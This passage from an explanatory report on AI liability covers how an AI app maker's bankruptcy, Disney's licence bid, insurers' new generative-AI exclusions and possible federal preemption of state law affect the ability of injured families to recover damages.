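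The company owes more than $50 million. Disney has offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's technology, and that offer sets the starting price for an auction. If no other money came in, creditors would receive less than 40 cents on the dollar on average, before the cost of the bankruptcy. Secured lenders are paid first, and people with injury claims usually have no security. Bankruptcy also automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company.

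Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the technology to remain in use under licence, and reports that Disney is hiring much of the staff. Someone who buys a licence doesn't normally take on the seller's old liabilities. The ruling that Garcia could sue Google may therefore matter more to families who have not settled than the ruling against the app's maker, because Google can pay damages.

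A company also has less reason to be careful if it would go bankrupt before paying for all the harm it caused. Suppose a start-up worth $5 million has a 10 per cent chance of causing $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, but the owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $500,000. They would save money by not buying a $2 million safeguard, even if it removed the danger entirely. Compulsory insurance would change this, because an insurer facing the full loss would charge the company far more if it lacked the safeguard.

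Insurers, by contrast, have been moving to limit their coverage of harm caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injuries and damage arising from generative AI. Insurers have few past claims on which to base prices, and many losses could occur at once because one faulty model update can reach thousands of deployers overnight. A deployer such as the pharmacy should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers an injury caused by a chatbot's answer. It should also ask whether the provider has insurance to back any indemnity it has promised. Even a good policy usually excludes deliberate harm, and California doesn't allow insurance to cover punitive damages.

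### Federal override of state law

Nearly all these American claims depend on state law. An executive order can't override state law, but Congress can. A federal statute could end people's right to sue without mentioning lawsuits.

Two Supreme Court decisions show how much the wording of a federal statute affects whether people can sue. In 2008 the court ruled that patients generally can't sue in state court over the design of a medical device that has gone through full federal approval. The statute barred additional state "requirements", and the court counted a successful lawsuit as one. A year later it let a patient sue a drug maker over an inadequate warning on a federally approved label, because Congress had passed no such bar for prescription drugs.

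A federal AI law that required safety tests and barred further state requirements could therefore end suits like *Raine*, even if its supporters only meant to stop states from passing conflicting regulations. A company that passed a weak federal test might then owe nothing to a family it had injured. If Congress wants national safety standards without that result, it should specify in the statute that injured people can still sue under state law, and that passing a federal test is evidence of care but not a complete defence.
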